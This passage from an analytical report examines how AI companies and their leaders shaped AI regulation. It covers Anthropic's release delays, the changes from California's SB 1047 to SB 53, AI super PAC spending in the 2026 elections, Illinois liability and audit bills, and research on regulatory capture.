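Voluntary sacrifices should help distinguish conviction from self-interest. In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were a bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge. The company has also promised to try waiting 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

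The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours a pause, estimated how much these measures would slow dangerous AI (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, applied to every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
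| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, applied to every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that 2–3 days is slightly too low, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to approach six weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Developers would keep using their best approved model, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimates come from the same model, so they do not independently confirm each other. Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, much more than either estimate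 gives for the waiting period he proposes, although his plan would let an agency lengthen it.

A delay can be expensive even if it does very little for safety. Anthropic was taking in roughly $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If its next model raised sales by a tenth, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $780 million. A company that wanted only good publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it. But VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Any chief executive whose staff could easily leave would have to take those views seriously.

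Neither company has yet had to comply with a federal version of the rules it asked for. In September ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were not rushing to act, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was still no new law. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised their demands, proposing that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. An executive takes relatively little risk by asking for strict rules when legislators seem unlikely to pass them. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits was a bigger commitment, because the state was about to make them law.

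### Six companies and two Californian bills

A company could consistently oppose SB 1047 in 2024 and accept SB 53 in 2025, because SB 1047 was the more threatening of the two Californian bills. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, required developers to be able to shut them down, and banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training. For a $500 million training run, that is up to $50 million, fifty times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Comparing companies that faced the same bill at the same time provides a different test.

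The table includes two features of the companies' business that might explain their positions. "Not established" means the company's own position is uncertain, not that it had none.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Had released open weights by 2024? | Sold mainly to businesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed; later counted it among the laws it had supported | No recent language model | No |
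| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then leaned in favour | Endorsed | No | Yes |
| Google | Opposed | Not established | Smaller models only | No |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it became law | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Not established | Not established | Smaller models only | Yes |
| xAI | Musk backed it personally | Not established | Yes | No |

Whether a company releases open weights fits the positions Meta and Anthropic took on SB 1047, but not those of the other three companies whose positions are known. Meta had an obvious reason to oppose the bill, because a developer can't shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but Meta could still have faced claims over what others did with its models. Meta was milder about SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish documents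 and is no harder for an open-weight developer to follow. If open weights were the main reason for opposing SB 1047, however, OpenAI and Google should have minded it much less, and Musk should have opposed it.

Reliance on revenue from business customers matches the companies' positions on SB 1047 better, with xAI the only exception. Businesses want suppliers they can trust, so a company that depends on them has more to gain from rules that make its safety claims credible. In 2024 OpenAI earned most of its money from consumer subscriptions, while Google and Meta relied on advertising. All three opposed the bill, while Anthropic, which sold mainly to businesses, leaned in favour.

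Of the companies whose positions are known, only Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, and only Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Its customers and its leaders therefore explain its position equally well. Microsoft would be the best test of which explanation is right, because it sells to businesses but its leaders didn't leave OpenAI over safety. If its lobbyists opposed SB 1047, business customers would look like a weak explanation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said around the end of November 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation", but by then most of his rivals were saying much the same.

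Musk's support for SB 1047 is the strongest sign in the table that a leader's own views matter. His company sold little to businesses, had released a model's weights and would have come under the law as its models grew. Musk had been warning about AI for a decade. But he was suing OpenAI at the time, and a law that slowed the leading developers would have given xAI a chance to catch up. He gave his support in a social media post, which costs much less than a lobbying campaign. xAI also later published less about safety than most of its rivals.

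OpenAI's position changed a lot because of circumstances, while the company was led by the same two people. In about 14 months, it went from asking for protection against state laws to endorsing one with mandatory audits. Anthropic had less to change, because it had leaned towards SB 1047 and was the first large developer to endorse SB 53. The bills treated the two companies alike, so the difference in their starting positions must come from their customers, their staff or their founders.

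## Do AI companies write the rules that are meant to constrain them?

AI companies' lobbyists ask legislators to change bills, and some of the companies' executives pay for campaigns against the legislators who write them. The companies' conduct therefore shapes the rules as well as being shaped by them. This reverse causation makes it harder to compare the influence of rules with that of leaders. If a chief executive helped to weaken a law, for example, the law's effects are partly that person's doing.

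Suppose the invented disclosure law, which raised two companies' scores by 40 points, would have raised them by 60 if the companies' lobbyists had not persuaded legislators to weaken it. A researcher who studied only the finished law would credit it with 40 points and miss the 20 lost to lobbying. Those 20 points count as the leaders' influence only if other people in their jobs would have lobbied differently. If any chief executive would have fought the bill because of what it cost, the loss is due to incentives.

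### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California's legislators cut back SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, they dropped a proposed state regulator and limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic had asked for both changes, so a company that ends up favouring a bill may also have helped to narrow it.

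After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, then wrote SB 53, which his office described as enacting the group's recommendations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*). An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes between the two bills and what legislators cut from SB 53 shortly before it passed.

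| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the late cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability to the state | Damages, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training computation (30% for repeat offences) | Penalty of up to $10 million | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| Outside audits | Every year | From 2030 | None |
| Power to stop a release | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk; Attorney General could seek a court order | None | None |
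| Whistleblower protection | Employees who report violations | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | Model costs over $100 million to train | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |

The new bill left out the vetoed SB 1047's release ban, its duty to be able to shut a model down, the state board that would have updated the rules, and the checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. These removals followed the experts' report, which concentrated on transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and which developers to cover. Industry pressure may still have contributed, because the veto that led to the report came after a campaign in which 165 organisations opposed SB 1047, according to the nonprofit newsroom San Francisco Public Press.

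By contrast, legislators went against the experts when they removed the audits, which had reflected the experts' report, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. According to the committee's analysis, legislators made this and the other late cuts "to address opposition concerns". Those cuts included the smaller fine, the higher revenue threshold and the loss of protection for contractors. Legislators also made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

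The committee had approved the stronger version by ten votes to none, so the cuts weren't needed to win its members' support. The greater worry was probably another veto. San Francisco Public Press reports that the governor's office and technology companies took part in the talks that preceded the amendments of 29 August and 5 September 2025. Outsiders can't tell who asked for which changes. The same outlet later reported that Wiener seemed unable in November 2025 to recall key details of the late changes to whistleblower protection, and that a legislative committee did not release any direct communications with his office.

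Newsom's veto message doesn't explain the cuts either. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The final SB 53 excludes models below its computing threshold, although an earlier version covered them. He also asked for "severe consequences for bad actors", but legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine by 90% shortly before he signed it.

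Together, the late cuts had a larger effect than that. Under the earlier version, the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties would have had about $100 million in revenue, so a $10 million fine would have cost it 10% of a year's revenue. Under the signed version, that company has about $500 million in revenue, and one violation can cost it 0.2% of that. The cut hardly matters to a company with $50 billion in revenue, because even the original fine was only 0.02% of its revenue.

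It is hard to trace any of this to a particular chief executive, because the opponents the committee names are trade and business associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while TechNet and two others would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Associations tend to ask for what their members have in common, so their opposition suggests shared incentives more than one leader's outlook. But associations also let a company fight a bill without opposing it publicly under its own name, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that developers' leaders did not all want the same thing.

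### The president's own money

Companies can also try to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Chris Lehane helped set up, wants a single federal framework to override stricter state laws. Its committees raised $80.8 million for the 2026 elections, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's campaign-finance tracker. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million between them.

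The network told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, although the main super PAC's filing showed $50.3 million. By April 2026 it was claiming over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The larger totals include affiliated groups, one of which, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. They may also include promised donations, since the network had said the Brockmans would give $50 million.

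OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Lehane. The Brockmans' gift was more than eight times as large. Studies that measure companies' politics by their lobbying budgets would leave out the gift because it was not the company's money.

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had never given money to a super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations". It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity.

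Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI within the network, described it differently. A month earlier he had named OpenAI as one of his project's four funders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the super PAC's two leaders and not with him. Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network and that those two leaders made every decision. OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start and was no longer involved. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, which would reconcile his first remark with the denials but would not explain why he thought the funders had a say.

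The network's positions moved with OpenAI's. After OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill with mandatory audits, Build American AI endorsed it too. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against one of the act's authors. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which gave twice as much as the Brockmans, opposed both bills. This is some evidence that OpenAI's preferences mattered to the network, though the bills may also have been easier to endorse because they had already passed.

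OpenAI's staff also influenced where the money went. They had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May, before the company's statement. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten days after the statement, Brockman told employees he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. The headline of *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with Brockman's reversal, and the rival super PAC also cited pressure from outside the company.

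The Brockmans' donation is one of the clearest cases of a leader's own choice affecting policy conduct. No law or investor is known to have required it, and OpenAI's other leaders gave nothing comparable to the network. But the network also raised about $56 million from other donors. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies and had financial reasons to pay for such a campaign whoever ran OpenAI.

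### Anthropic's side and the 2026 elections

Anthropic has backed the opposing network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. It gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. The group's spokesman said the money could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article on the website of the Office of Representative Lieu. Even with that restriction, the gift can free the group to spend more of its other money on elections. Anthropic made the gift as a company and disclosed it, although the nonprofit doesn't publish a list of its donors.

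By late June the safety-minded groups had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Much of that went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him. Bores lost by just over 4,000 votes. The winner, Micah Lasher, had the endorsement of the district's longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, which may have mattered more than either side's advertisements. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not clearly give Leading the Future an ally.

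In November, the candidate Leading the Future had spent the most on in a competitive race lost. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the Republicans that either AI super PAC network backed in the closest races lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

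The defeats don't prove that the money backfired. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Voters do seem to have opposed the industry's building plans, since they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Victories can be just as misleading when a donor backs candidates who were certain to win. Those candidates may still be grateful for the help, but the donor has not changed the result. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the money the crypto and AI industries spent on competitive races went to losers. Crypto groups accounted for $170 million of the combined $250 million, so that finding is mainly about them.

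Super PACs can also influence legislators who never become targets. An analyst in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) argued that much of the point was to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter regulation. If a legislator quietly drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign, the election results won't show it. That fear is probably weaker after November, but nobody has measured it.

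### Who asked for protection from lawsuits and state laws?

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, a bill to limit AI developers' liability for the worst disasters (PPC Land (2026)). A frontier developer that met certain conditions would not be liable if its model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or over $1 billion in property damage. This exemption would not cover harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

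A developer that was careless but not reckless would therefore pay no damages. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million to remove a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. If it can afford the damages and courts would hold it liable, the precaution saves it $100 million on average. With the shield, the developer saves $20 million by doing nothing, provided no court would call that reckless. Shavell worried about disasters too large for companies to pay for, but the shield would also remove liability for disasters that the richest developers could pay for.

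OpenAI dropped its support for the liability shield within weeks of complaints from its employees and endorsed the audit bill, SB 315. The shield had also brought bad publicity by then, so the complaints may not have decided the change. The company's incentives do not fully explain why it backed the shield, because Anthropic would have gained the same immunity and objected.

Proposals to override state law have had broader support. OpenAI asked for an override in March 2025, and Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 would have created one for frontier AI. Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for an override in 2025. A newer group, Innovation Council Action, has pledged around $100 million to promote deregulation, according to The Next Web (2026). Any company that sells across the country saves money by following one set of rules instead of fifty, so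 it isn't surprising that rivals with very different leaders have asked for the same thing. They disagree more about how strict that one set should be.

### Research on regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how AI companies might achieve it. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The experts were mostly worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Their answers suggest which methods to investigate, but they can't show how often any of them changed a law.

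Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of the worry about information: the theory that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, so Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources cited in each comment, then sorted the commenters into groups such as businesses, universities and civil society organisations.

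In comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies use information to capture regulators.

Counting citations is an imperfect way to measure a company's advantage, however. If a developer's comment tells an agency that the company's unpublished tests found no danger, it cites nothing, yet the agency may have no other source. The study also covers only companies' public written comments, and a study like it would have missed the late cuts to SB 53, which came out of talks.

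Comments do not necessarily change rules. Tran and colleagues cite research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but also an analysis of 854 federal rules in which agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time they cited a comment. They also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match an industry's wishes without the industry having captured anyone. SB 53 matched many of the industry's wishes, but also some of the experts'.

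### Where companies lost

AI companies would face far fewer rules if they controlled them. The Senate stripped the ban on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill even though the industry supported the ban. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) soon described Wiener's new bill, SB 53, as robust. California passed AB 316 in the same session. According to the privacy group EPIC, that law stops companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Less than a year after legislators deleted audits from SB 53, Illinois made them law.

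A law also outlasts the people who lobbied over it. Anyone who takes over from Altman or Amodei will have to publish a safety framework, even if they think it is a waste of time, and will inherit the $1 million limit on fines. In 2025 a lobbyist who persuaded a few officials in Sacramento could change what every later chief executive of a large developer would have to do. Once the law took effect, an executive who disliked it could only comply, break it or try to get it changed. Leaders therefore probably have the most influence over rules while legislators are still writing them, and studies of how companies behave under a finished law will miss that influence.

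A law can still change after a governor signs it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change which developers and models SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make some of those changes directly. Under the final law, the legislature must vote on any change, which gives the companies another chance to lobby.
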